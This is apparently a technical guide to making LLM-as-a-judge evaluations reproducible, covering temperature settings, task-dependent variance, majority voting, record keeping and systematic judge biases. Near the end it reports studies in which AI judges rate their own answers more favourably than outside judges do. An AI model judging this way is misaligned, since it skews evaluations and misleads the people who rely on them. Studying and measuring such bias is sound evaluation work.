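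Other evidence suggests that some inconsistency in pairwise judging has little to do with sampling. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a measure called intra-pair instability for two Qwen3 models at five temperatures from 0.1 to 0.9. On the harder of two test sets, instability stayed between 0.378 and 0.379 for the smaller model and between 0.405 and 0.415 for the larger. If sampling had been the main cause, instability should have grown with temperature.

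### What temperature changes

Li and colleagues ran the broadest of these temperature tests. They gave open models 500 questions with pairs of answers, at six temperatures from 0.01 to 3, and repeated every condition with ten random seeds. Human preferences were available for 350 of the questions. The judges either compared the two answers directly or scored each on its own, with the higher score deciding the winner. The researchers used one prompt for a verdict alone and another for reasoning followed by a verdict.

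Their consistency measure is the share of consecutive runs that gave the same verdict. The table shows results for the 350 questions with human labels. Each cell gives the values at temperatures 0.01, 1 and 3.

| Judge and set-up | Consistency | Agreement with people | Unparseable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B, pairwise, verdict only | 98%, 96%, 84% | 61%, 62%, 59% | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, pairwise, reasoning first | 94%, 90%, 66% | 59%, 59%, 53% | 4%, 6%, 37% |
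| Qwen3-Next-80B, scores, verdict only | 95%, 87%, 76% | 54%, 54%, 52% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, scores, reasoning first | 91%, 82%, 63% | 54%, 53%, 50% | 1%, 2%, 13% |
| Gemma 3 27B, pairwise, verdict only | 100%, 99%, 93% | 59%, 59%, 58% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, pairwise, reasoning first | 99%, 96%, 86% | 56%, 56%, 55% | 0%, 0%, 7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, scores, verdict only | 98%, 87%, 74% | 51%, 50%, 49% | 0%, 0%, 0% |
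| Gemma 3 27B, scores, reasoning first | 94%, 82%, 63% | 48%, 48%, 47% | 0%, 0%, 1% |

Consistency fell in every row as temperature rose from 0.01 to 1, while agreement with people changed by at most one percentage point. This fits the paper's argument that temperature affects how often verdicts repeat more than how often they are right. An evaluator who checks a judge only against human labels could therefore miss a large drop in consistency.

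How the judge was prompted mattered about as much as the temperature. Gemma's pairwise verdicts barely changed at temperature 1, but the winners derived from its separate scores changed in 13% of consecutive runs. Two similar answers often get equal or neighbouring scores, so a one-point change in either score can create or remove a winner. Asking for reasoning first made verdicts less consistent in every row, as expected if a longer text gives two runs more places to diverge.

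Judges can also fail to return a usable verdict. These judges had to reply in JSON, a structured text format, and replies in any other form could not be used. In pairwise comparison with the reasoning prompt at temperature 3, Qwen3-Next-80B failed more than a third of the time. On the other 150 questions, from the harder benchmark MMLU-Pro, it failed in 25% of pairwise runs even at a temperature of 0.01. Lowering the temperature further would not fix that, and dropping the failed replies could distort a violation rate if long or difficult outputs cause more failures. The reference verdicts for those 150 questions came from GPT-5.4, so the paper's agreement figures for them do not measure agreement with people.

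Lowering the temperature makes some hosted judges more consistent but has little effect on others. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, had five models score answers from a company's chatbot for relevance, accuracy and completeness on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model scored every answer ten times at each of two temperatures, 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the spread of repeated scores fell to almost nothing for Gemini 2.5 Flash and clearly shrank for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. It hardly changed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Haiku's completeness scores varied slightly more at temperature 0 than at 1.

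Lau found the most variation in scores for completeness, which the prompt defined only as a complete response to the question. A judge could reasonably give full marks to an answer explaining why the request can't be met, or mark it down for suggesting no alternative. Average scores were similar at both temperatures, but some individual scores varied widely between runs. At temperature 1, Gemini gave a few answers a 0 for accuracy in some runs and a 1 in others.

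*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a pre-registered study of essay scoring, estimated that sampling at a temperature of 0.7 accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between runs, depending on which of 11 judges did the scoring. At temperature zero, the judge at the lower end would still have 79% of its original standard deviation (the square root of 0.62). One judge became fully deterministic, and no judge's average score moved by more than 9 points out of 1,000.

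A setting that stabilised one judge's verdicts may not stabilise another's. An evaluator can find out only by repeating some calls to the judge in question.

### How much the task matters

The same model can be nearly deterministic on one task and unstable on another. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues tested this in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026). DeepSeek-V3.2, at temperature zero, marked 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions five times, and 60 scripts of five short essays six times.

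On the physics questions, 89.4% of answers received the same mark in all five runs when the prompt included no solution. The share was 93.4% with the correct solution and 89.5% with a deliberately false one. Most changes were small. Of the 123 answers whose marks varied when the prompt included no solution, 100 varied by a single mark. Larger changes occurred mainly on questions with several steps and more marks available.

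On the essays, only about 10% of the individual marks were the same in all six runs. None of the 60 scripts received the same total every time. The totals had a typical standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some totals varied by as much as 15 marks.

Part of this contrast comes from the scales. Most of the physics questions carried one or two marks, so the judge had only two or three possible scores. Each essay was marked out of 20, which makes exact agreement less likely. Dividing the spread by the marks available gives a fairer comparison. If the five essay marks in a script vary independently, a standard deviation of 3 in the total implies about 1.3 per essay, or 7% of the scale. For the physics questions, Yeadon and colleagues report average standard deviations of 0.015 to 0.052 marks at temperatures of 0.4 and 0.8, or about 1% to 3.5% of the average question's 1.5 marks.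 By this measure, the essay marks still varied roughly two to seven times as much.

A likely explanation for the difference is that an essay seldom has one clearly correct mark, so neighbouring marks such as 13 and 14 out of 20 may be nearly tied. A numerical physics answer is usually right or wrong, so the judge's mark is less uncertain. Longer reasoning does not explain the difference, since the prompts for both tasks asked for a bare mark.

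Raising the temperature had little effect on the physics questions. At 0.4 and 0.8, between 91% and 97% of the marks were the same in all five runs, no worse than at zero. For the essays, the team also ran the model through two independent hosting companies. The companies' average marks differed by only about 2, and their rankings of the essays had a correlation of 0.93, so switching hosts could not account for the variation in marks for the same essay.

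Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, also found large differences between tasks. Three open models each judged the same texts three times at a temperature of 0.6. One task was to say whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and another was to pick the better of two conversations. The study measured the judges' agreement with themselves by Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

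Here D_o is the disagreement observed between runs, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same verdicts were shuffled at random among the items. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers treat 0.8 as the threshold for good reliability.

| Judge | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
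| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

These values look much worse than the flip rates above because they measure something different. Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3% of the conversations. On the other 38.7%, at least one of the three verdicts differed from the rest, so the average flip rate is at least a third of 38.7%, or 12.9%. That is close to the 13% to 14% that Yagubyan found with different judges and pairs.

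The same rate of disagreement lowers alpha more when one verdict is rare. Suppose that 2% of outputs fail in each of two runs and that the runs disagree on 1% of all outputs. Randomly shuffling the verdicts would produce disagreement on 2 × 0.02 × 0.98, or 3.92%, of outputs, so alpha is 1 − 1/3.92, or 0.74. That is below the usual threshold, even though the runs agree on 99% of outputs. The low value is informative because there are half as many disagreements as there are failures in either run.

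In a third test, the same judges rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The two newer models repeated their ratings well for coherence and factual consistency but poorly for fluency. Anyone whose rubric covers several qualities should therefore measure repeatability separately for each one.

Haldar and Hockenmaier's figures give little support to their further conclusion that turning off sampling makes judges less accurate. On the summaries, accuracy without sampling was 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points below the average of single runs with sampling, a gap no larger than the ordinary variation between those runs. The majority verdict of three runs was 1.2 to 2.5 points more accurate than the average single run.

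### Why totals are steadier than verdicts

A judge can change many individual verdicts and still give almost the same overall score. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) shows this on a benchmark of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists. The judge, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, marks each listed element as correct or incorrect, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 that penalises wrong and missing elements. The judge graded the stored answers of three models five times at a temperature of 0.7.

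| Model graded | Answers with the same score in all five runs | Lowest and highest overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.3% | 0.3465, 0.3473 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.0% | 0.2794, 0.2811 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.9% | 0.2526, 0.2536 |

More than a tenth of the answers changed score at least once, but no overall score moved by more than 0.0017. Easy cases may partly explain why the other answers kept their scores. In the main evaluation, 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers scored zero, and a list with no correct items is easy to judge.

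Independent changes would produce this pattern. If output i fails with probability p_i on each run, and the verdicts are independent, the number of fails has a standard deviation of

√( Σ p_i (1 − p_i) )

Outputs whose verdict never changes add nothing to the sum. When the number of borderline outputs grows a hundredfold, the standard deviation of the count grows only tenfold, so the rate becomes steadier. The same reasoning fits ListQA. If about 12% of the answers varied, each with a standard deviation of 0.15, the scores from five runs of 9,045 questions would typically span about 0.0013. The three observed ranges were 0.0008, 0.0017 and 0.0010.

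Because some flips favour one model and some the other, this cancellation also makes large ranking reversals less likely than Yagubyan's "noise budget" suggests. The paper calculates that a single run of a 100-question benchmark would contain 13.6 incorrect outcomes, and warns that this could reverse the ranking of models up to 10 points apart. With the study's flip rates, and ignoring ties, the number of wins would have a standard deviation of about 3, and two runs would typically differ by fewer than 5 wins. That is enough to swap models with close scores, but reversing a 10-point gap would be unusual.

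Results differ more between runs when the evaluation is small. In the example with 100,000 outputs and 1,000 evenly balanced borderline cases, two runs typically differ by 0.02 percentage points. With 1,000 outputs and 10 such cases, they typically differ by 0.2 points.

Cancellation also weakens if verdicts tend to move together within a run, as they may after a model update. For the 1,000 borderline cases, a correlation r between any two verdicts multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + 999r):

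| Correlation between verdicts | Typical difference between two runs | Change in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 outputs | 0.02 points |
| 0.01 | 74 outputs | 0.07 points |
| 0.05 | 160 outputs | 0.16 points |

A correlation of 0.01 would be almost impossible to notice in any pair of outputs, but it more than triples the variation in the total.

Even independent flips can bias the reported violation rate upward when violations are rare, because there are more passes to flip than fails. Suppose a judge usually fails 2,000 of 100,000 outputs and passes the other 98,000, and each call has a 0.5% chance of returning the opposite verdict. A run would then flip about 10 fails to passes and 490 passes to fails, raising the reported rate by almost a quarter, from 2% to about 2.48%. Two runs would typically differ by only 0.03 percentage points, so comparing them would not reveal the error.

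## Setting up a judge whose results can be reproduced

Evaluators have usually set a judge's temperature to zero to make its verdicts more consistent, but several of the strongest hosted models no longer allow that setting. Anyone who uses these models as judges has to accept some variation, measure it, and keep a record that lets other people check the result.

### Which models still accept a temperature setting

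Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* advises developers to leave temperature out of their requests, along with top_p and top_k, which limit the tokens the model may draw. Some values of these settings return an error. For an earlier model in the series, AWS's *Claude Fable 5* says temperature must be 1.0 or unset.

OpenAI restricts when users can set temperature according to reasoning effort, the setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-5.4* lists temperature as available only when the effort is "none", that model's default. At any other effort level, setting a temperature returns an error. *Using GPT-6* has the same rule for the newer family, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not offer "none", so they cannot run at a chosen temperature. That guide does not cover GPT-6.2 Astra.

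At first Google only advised developers to keep the default temperature of its Gemini 3 models, because it had optimised their reasoning for that value. On July 21, 2026, Google deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k in its Gemini service. According to Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the servers ignore all three. An evaluator can easily miss this, because a request that sets the temperature to zero still succeeds.

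| Model | Temperature |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Leave out; some values return an error |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Available only with reasoning off |
| GPT-5.4 | Available only with reasoning off, the default |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No effect |

It is less clear whether temperature has any effect on Gemini 4 Argon, which Google released in October 2026. Google's *What's new in Gemini 4 Argon* describes three thinking levels, with medium as the default. Neon, a company that passes requests on to Google, lists temperature as supported for this model on one of its endpoints, but that may mean only that a request that sets it goes through.

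To check whether a model's temperature setting has any effect, the evaluator can ask the model for a random word 20 times at temperature zero and 20 times at the default. If the words vary as much at zero as at the default, the setting has no effect. If they hardly vary at either temperature, the result is uninformative and the evaluator needs a different prompt.

When reasoning is on, OpenAI's GPT-6 models don't let evaluators set the temperature. They also stop returning token probabilities, which could have shown from a single call how close a verdict was. Claude Fable 5.2 rejects requests in which the developer writes the first words of the model's reply, a common way to get a one-word verdict. Anthropic also found that a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop the model from thinking at medium effort or above. On these models, an evaluator can find borderline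 outputs only by calling the judge more than once.

### Open and hosted judges

An evaluator who needs other people to get identical verdicts should use an open-weight judge, a model whose weights anyone can download. The provider cannot change or withdraw weights that the evaluator has already downloaded. With a deterministic serving mode, such as those in vLLM and SGLang, anyone with the same weights, software and type of GPU can reproduce the run. This suits a public benchmark, or a test that both sides of a dispute need to check. However, the evaluator has to run the hardware, and the open model may be a worse judge than the best hosted ones.

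Some hosted models still accept temperature zero, including GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. Cohere's models accept temperatures from 0 to 1 and also a seed. Cohere's documentation says that the same seed gives the same tokens, but warns that model updates may invalidate the seed. It also says that temperature zero will always yield the same output. Other hosted models have often varied at that setting, so an evaluator should check this on a few dozen outputs first.

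Turning off a judge's reasoning so that you can set its temperature can make it less accurate. *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) tested five OpenAI and Google models on grading 900 school students' conversations about mathematics problems. Each call graded one criterion as met or not met. The study compared the models' grades with the majority grade of three trained people, using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. GPT-5.4 scored 0.70 with reasoning off and 0.76 at low effort, while the price rose only from $3.22 to $3.95 per 1,000 calls. Two smaller versions, GPT-5.4 Mini and Nano, did worse at low effort than with reasoning off, so the best setting depends on the model.

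The remaining option is a stronger hosted judge that samples its verdicts. The evaluator cannot make the verdicts repeat exactly, but can measure how much they vary and report that with the result. Such a judge is a reasonable choice in the worked example, where the evaluator needs only an overall rate. At Claude Fable 5.2's prices of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, a call that reads 3,000 tokens and writes 400 would cost $0.04. The example keeps the earlier figure of $0.05.

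### What greedy decoding does to borderline outputs

Greedy decoding (temperature zero) can shift the measured violation rate, so it is not always the better choice, even where it is available. Suppose a judge answers in one word and gives "fail" a probability of 0.4 on each of 100 outputs. At temperature 1 it fails about 40 of them, give or take 5, while at temperature zero it fails none in any run.

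Whether sampling or greedy decoding gives the better result depends on how many of the outputs are violations. If 40 of the 100 are violations and the judge can't distinguish them from the rest, sampling gives the right rate, but each verdict has only a 52% chance of being correct (0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). Greedy decoding is correct on 60 of the 100 but misses every violation. If none of the outputs is a violation, greedy decoding gets both the verdicts and the rate right. The evaluator needs human labels to determine which case applies, because a judge that fails an output 40% of the time may be far too strict or far too lenient.

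The shift is smaller when borderline outputs lie on both sides of 0.5. If 50 outputs each have a 0.4 probability of being graded a failure and another 50 have a 0.6 probability, sampling and greedy decoding would both give about 50 failures. An evaluator shouldn't count on that balance, since one strict sentence in a rubric can push most doubtful outputs the same way. If the model allows both settings, the evaluator can grade the same few hundred outputs with each and compare the failure rates. A clear difference means the published rate depends on the setting, so the evaluator should report both figures.

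### More outputs or more verdicts on each

When an evaluator uses a sampling judge to estimate a rate on a fixed budget, grading many outputs once is nearly always better than grading fewer outputs several times.

Let p_i be the probability that the judge fails output i on any one call. The evaluator draws n outputs at random from a large collection, gets k independent verdicts on each, and reports the average of all nk verdicts. The variance of that average is

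Var(p_i)/n + E[p_i(1 − p_i)]/(nk)

The first term comes from sampling the outputs, since another sample would contain a different mix of clear passes, clear fails and borderline cases. The second comes from the judge's inconsistency. More repeats reduce only the second term, while more outputs reduce both. The standard error is the square root of their sum.

Suppose the judge always fails 20% of the outputs, always passes 70%, and fails each of the remaining 10% half the time (p = 0.5). The overall failure rate is then 25%. The variance from the draw of outputs, Var(p_i), is 0.1625, and the variance from the judge's inconsistency, E[p_i(1 − p_i)], is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the draw of outputs matters far more.

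| Outputs | Verdicts on each | Judge calls | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.4 points |
| 500 | 2 | 1,000 | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 2.9 points |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.6 points |
| 1,000 | 5 | 5,000 | 1.3 points |

With 1,000 judge calls, judging 200 outputs five times each gives twice the standard error of judging 1,000 outputs once each. More verdicts on the same 200 outputs cannot lower it below about 2.9 points. For 1,000 outputs, going from one verdict to five on each takes 4,000 extra calls and lowers the standard error only from 1.4 to 1.3 points.

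The worked example gives a similar answer. Suppose that, among its 100,000 outputs, the 2% rate comes from 1,500 clear violations and 1,000 borderline outputs that the judge flags half the time. A budget of $50 pays for 1,000 verdicts. Judging 1,000 different outputs once each gives a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, compared with 0.94 for judging 200 outputs five times each.

An evaluator can estimate both terms by judging a few hundred outputs twice. The share on which the two runs disagree is, on average, twice E[p_i(1 − p_i)]. In the example with the 25% rate, the runs would disagree on 5% of outputs, so E[p_i(1 − p_i)] is 0.025. The variance of a single verdict is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and subtracting 0.025 leaves 0.1625 for Var(p_i).

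A second verdict on each output can be worth its cost if outputs are expensive to obtain. This happens only when obtaining one more output costs over 2 × Var(p_i)/E[p_i(1 − p_i)] times as much as a judge call. In this example the threshold is 13 times, or $0.65 per output if a judge call costs $0.05. A chatbot's answer usually costs much less than that, but an AI agent's attempt at a long task can cost more.

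Repeats also help when the set of outputs is fixed. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 stored outputs and wants to know whether a reworded rubric changes the rate on exactly those outputs. The outputs are not a random sample here, so only the second term of the formula remains. The rate then has a standard error of 0.5 points with one verdict per output and 0.22 points with five. Even if the rewording had no effect, the old and new rates would typically differ by 0.7 points with single verdicts and 0.3 with five, so an evaluator looking for a one-point shift would need the repeats.

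All this assumes that the verdicts are independent. At temperature zero, repeated verdicts are mostly identical, so five provide little more information than one.

### When a majority vote helps

Repeating a judgment is most useful when a single verdict has consequences, for example when it decides whether a company blocks a user or a model passes a required test. The evaluator can then call the judge an odd number of times and take the majority verdict. The table gives the chance that this majority matches the verdict the judge would return more often over many calls.

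| Chance of the usual verdict on one call | 3 votes | 5 votes | 11 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 92% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Majority voting needs few votes when the judge usually gives the same verdict and many more when its verdicts often flip. Yagubyan found the same pattern in the experiment with 29 closely matched pairs of answers at temperature 1. A single trial matched the majority verdict of the 50 trials 86.6% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement with that verdict took about 3 votes, and reaching 95% took 11. On the 15 pairs with the most flips, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not enough for 95%. The abstract is easy to misread because it mentions the 15 votes for difficult pairs right after the 95% target.

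These numbers do not apply to every set-up. Yagubyan randomized the answer order, so the votes also averaged out some of the judge's preference for one position, which would remain if the order were fixed. The paper recommends at least ten trials at temperature zero, but the vote counts come from temperature 1. At zero, most of the ten trials would repeat the same output unless the evaluator varied something else, such as the answer order.

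It is cheaper to add votes only where the judge is inconsistent. Yagubyan suggests 5 to 10 trials on every item and 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. A smaller version of this plan would work for the 1,000 outputs of which 100 are evenly balanced. Three votes on each output take 3,000 calls, and about 75 of the 100 balanced outputs will get a split vote. Eight more votes on each of those 75 bring the total to 3,600 calls, or $180, compared with 11,000 calls and $550 for eleven votes on every output. The other 25 or so balanced outputs would get three matching verdicts and be missed. Extra votes cannot settle an evenly balanced output anyway, since the winner is a matter of chance. A person should look at it, or the evaluator should report it as undecided.

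Majority voting can also distort a rate. For the 100 outputs that the judge fails with probability 0.4, about 40% of the individual verdicts are failures, however many the evaluator collects. If the evaluator counts majority verdicts instead, the expected number of failures falls to 32 with five votes per output, 25 with eleven and 7 with 51, approaching the zero that greedy decoding gives. To estimate a rate, evaluators should therefore average the individual verdicts and use majority verdicts only for decisions about single outputs.

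A stable majority verdict may still differ from human grades. Frohn tested this on 2,100 human-graded criteria from the mathematics conversations, with reasoning off or at its lowest level. The table gives Cohen's kappa against the human grades.

| Judge | One call, temperature 0 | One call, temperature 1 | Seven votes, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
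| GPT-5.4 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Using seven votes instead of one gave no statistically significant gain in accuracy. The judges were already consistent (kappa of 0.89 to 0.97 between their own repeated verdicts), so most of their disagreements with people recurred in every run. Extra votes can help more when a judge is less consistent, as they did for the open models in Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test.

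Frohn's prices suggest that one call with a little reasoning is a better use of money than seven votes without it. Per 1,000 criteria, seven votes from GPT-5.4 with reasoning off cost about $22.50 and reach 0.71, while one call at low effort costs $3.95 and reaches 0.76. A single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at its low thinking level costs $3.88 and reaches 0.79.

The difference between temperatures is harder to explain. If a judge answers in one word, the majority verdict from many samples should be close to its temperature-zero verdict, because both pick the likelier answer. But GPT-5.4 Nano scored 0.76 by majority and only 0.56 at temperature zero. Its replies averaged 51 tokens, longer than a bare verdict, so it may have explained itself first. At temperature zero, it would then have followed a single line of argument, which may have ended in a verdict it reached less often overall.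 Frohn did not test this explanation, and the two larger models showed almost no difference. Still, the result counts against treating temperature zero as the safe default for small judges.

### What to store

Since a hosted judge may never repeat a run exactly, the stored record has to make the result checkable. For every judge call, the evaluator should keep:

- the model name in the request, the model name in the response, and the date
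- the full prompt, with the rubric and the output filled in
- all settings, including effort level, token limit and any temperature or seed, even where they are defaults
- the raw response, with the reason the model stopped writing
- the verdict that the software read from the response, or a note that it found none

When judgments are repeated, the evaluator should record every verdict, because the flip rate and the second term of the variance formula cannot be calculated from the majority verdict alone. The evaluator should also record which outputs were in the random sample and how they were drawn.

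A model name alone may not identify the judge. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's default version as "gpt-6-astra", without a date, so if the model behind that name changes, only the date of the call indicates which model was used. Some names are intended to be reassigned to newer models. Google pointed "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. Requests for a specific model can also be redirected. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so an evaluation run across that date with Gemini 3.7 Flash as the judge would have used two different models under one name.

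Default settings can also change unnoticed. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Claude Fable 5.2 to high, so an evaluator who switches between them by changing only the model name also changes the effort, and may attribute the whole difference in results to the new model. Setting the effort explicitly avoids this.

The exact wording of a judge's prompt matters because a paraphrase can change verdicts. Yagubyan paraphrased the prompt for two judges and ran each version 20 times on each of ten pairs. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and pair. Some of those changes were probably chance, since rerunning the original prompt 20 times could also have changed the majority on the closest pairs. The paper doesn't include that comparison, so 25% is best read as an upper figure for the effect of wording.

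Missing verdicts need the most care in safety evaluations. AWS warns that Claude Fable 5 refuses materially more requests than earlier Claude models. Its filters block some content about cybersecurity and biology, and a blocked request returns a successful response with "refusal" as the stop reason. A judge looking for dangerous advice will mostly find such content in outputs it should fail. Suppose the judge in the worked example refused to grade 400 of the 2,000 violations but graded every other output. If the software dropped the refused calls, the evaluator would report 1,600 violations among 99,600 outputs, or 1.6% instead of 2%.

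Developers can have Anthropic's servers retry refused requests on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. This fills in the missing verdicts, but a different model then judges the hardest cases, and only the model name in the response shows which ones.

A tight token limit can also leave verdicts missing. Thinking counts towards the limit on Claude Fable 5.2, so a judge that thinks for too long may run out of tokens before it writes a verdict. The evaluator should raise the limit and try again. If some verdicts are still missing, the report should give their number and calculate the rate twice, once counting them all as passes and once counting them all as fails.

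Saving the judge's raw response lets an evaluator correct mistakes in the software that reads it. For example, a program that searches for the word "fail" would wrongly count "this answer does not fail the rubric" as a failure. The evaluator can fix the program and rerun it on the saved text without paying for new judge calls.

### Recomputing a result and judging afresh

People use "reproducible" for two different checks. In the first, someone applies the same reading and counting rules to the judge's stored responses and recomputes the rate. The result should match exactly, whatever the judge's temperature was. This check takes almost no effort and doesn't require access to the model. It can reveal mistakes in the counting or in the handling of missing verdicts, but not wrong verdicts.

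The second check sends the stored outputs to the judge again. With a sampling judge the new rate will differ a little, so the original report should state the expected difference. For the 1,000 fixed outputs with one verdict each, two runs typically differ by 0.7 points, and only about one pair of runs in twenty would differ by more than 1.4 points. A larger gap suggests that the model, the prompt or a setting has changed, and the stored records can be used to find the change. If the second team also drew a new sample of 1,000 outputs, the typical difference would rise to 1.9 points, and a gap of 3 points would not be unusual.

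Other people can rerun the judge only until its provider retires the model. After that, they can still recompute the published rate from the record and have a different judge or a person grade the same outputs.

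## Checking the judge against human labels

Repeating a judge's verdicts does not reveal its systematic errors, so an evaluator also has to compare them with human labels.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, compared two small open judges, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with human raters. Each judge scored 300 answers from 0 to 100 three times, and nine people scored the same answers. Llama gave 97.3% of the answers the same score in all three runs, but its scores averaged 23 points higher than the people's and had a correlation of only 0.275 with the people's average. Qwen's scores were less consistent across runs but closer to the people's. Both judges are old, and a tiny GPT-2 model wrote the answers, so stronger judges may do much better.

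The table lists these results alongside those of two studies from earlier sections, Yeadon and colleagues' study of physics essays and Frohn's study of mathematics conversations. The studies use different measures, so only figures within a row are comparable, and only roughly.

| Study and judge | Judge with itself | Judge with people | People with one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiwari, Llama 3 8B | 97.3% identical | correlation 0.275 | correlation 0.967 |
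| Tiwari, Qwen2.5 7B | 92.3% identical | correlation 0.340 | correlation 0.967 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2, no guidance | rank correlation 0.82 | 0.15 | 0.054 |
| Yeadon and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3.2, with marking guidance | rank correlation 0.85 | −0.03 | 0.054 |
| Frohn, four judges | kappa 0.886 to 0.969 | kappa 0.564 to 0.756 | kappa 0.662 to 0.910 |

The essay results are weak evidence against the judge, even though they look the worst. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the essay scripts in nearly the same order each time, and that order was almost unrelated to the human ranking. But the five human markers hardly agreed with one another. If two markers correlate at 0.054, a standard formula for averaged ratings implies that even a judge that exactly matched a very large panel would correlate at only about 0.47 with the average of these five. In Tiwari's study, by contrast, disagreement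 among people cannot explain the gap.

A judge can also have a small average error and still be unable to tell good work from bad. When Yeadon and colleagues showed five models sample essays with their human marks, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13.4 to 3.2 points out of 100, less than the 6.8 points by which two people typically differed. But the rank correlation with the human marks was only 0.03. The sample marks were all between 12.2 and 14.2 out of 20, so a judge could get a small error by giving every essay about 13.

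### Testing for systematic errors

An evaluator can find some systematic errors without human labels by changing something that should not affect the verdict. Verdicts also vary between identical runs, so Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, measure the share of verdicts that change after the alteration and subtract the share that change when they resend the same prompt. If rewording a prompt changes 9% of verdicts and resending the original changes 6%, the rewording accounts for about 3 percentage points.

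**Order of presentation.** In pairwise comparison, the evaluator shows each pair in both orders and counts a win only if the judge picks the same answer twice. Lukassen and colleagues found that five 2026 judges, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, hardly ever changed their verdicts when the order changed. Some older or smaller judges do much worse. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that, in a test on summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever answer came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one pair.

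The direction of the bias can depend on the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second answer in the *BayesJudge* test, by 273 pairs to 27. Yagubyan reports the opposite preference, with the same model giving most of its votes to answer A on 21 of 29 pairs (72%). However, "A" may mean the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote rather than the first answer, so the 72% could reflect a preference for its own answers. Yagubyan's other judge, GPT-4.1-mini, favoured A on 59% of pairs, which could easily be chance.

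A pass/fail judge sees only one output, but its prompt still lists the verdicts in some order, and the evaluator can swap "pass" and "fail" in that list.

**Length.** Padding an output with text that adds nothing shows whether length alone changes the verdict. Lukassen and colleagues padded the worse answer in some pairs and the better answer in others, because rewarding length causes errors only when the worse answer is padded, and punishing length only when the better one is. A plain correlation between length and score is harder to interpret, since longer answers may be better. In Tiwari's data, people's scores also rose slightly with length. Adjusting for length changed Llama's correlation with people's scores only from 0.275 to 0.265, and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364, so length explains little of those judges' disagreement with people.

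**The judge's own style.** A judge may rank its own answers highly because it is biased towards them or because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, separates the two by comparing the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, so hiding the names would have given little protection.

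In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models made selections instead of writing text. Judges' preference for their own selections disappeared when they did not know who had made them, possibly because selections lack the recognisable style of written answers. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's lowered it, even when the label was false. Yeadon and colleagues found that AI judges gave lower marks to AI-written essays than to human-written ones, although people rated the two groups almost equally.

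Hard questions complicate the test because a judge that cannot solve a question may pick a wrong answer regardless of who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answers than those of a similarly capable model. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family, so the simplest precaution is to use a judge from a different developer than the model under evaluation.

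**Prompt wording.** The evaluator runs the judge with a paraphrased prompt and also repeats the original. If a faithful paraphrase changes many more verdicts than the repeat does, the rubric is probably too vague about the cases whose verdicts changed. Yagubyan's figure of 25% changed majority verdicts lacks this comparison with a repeat.

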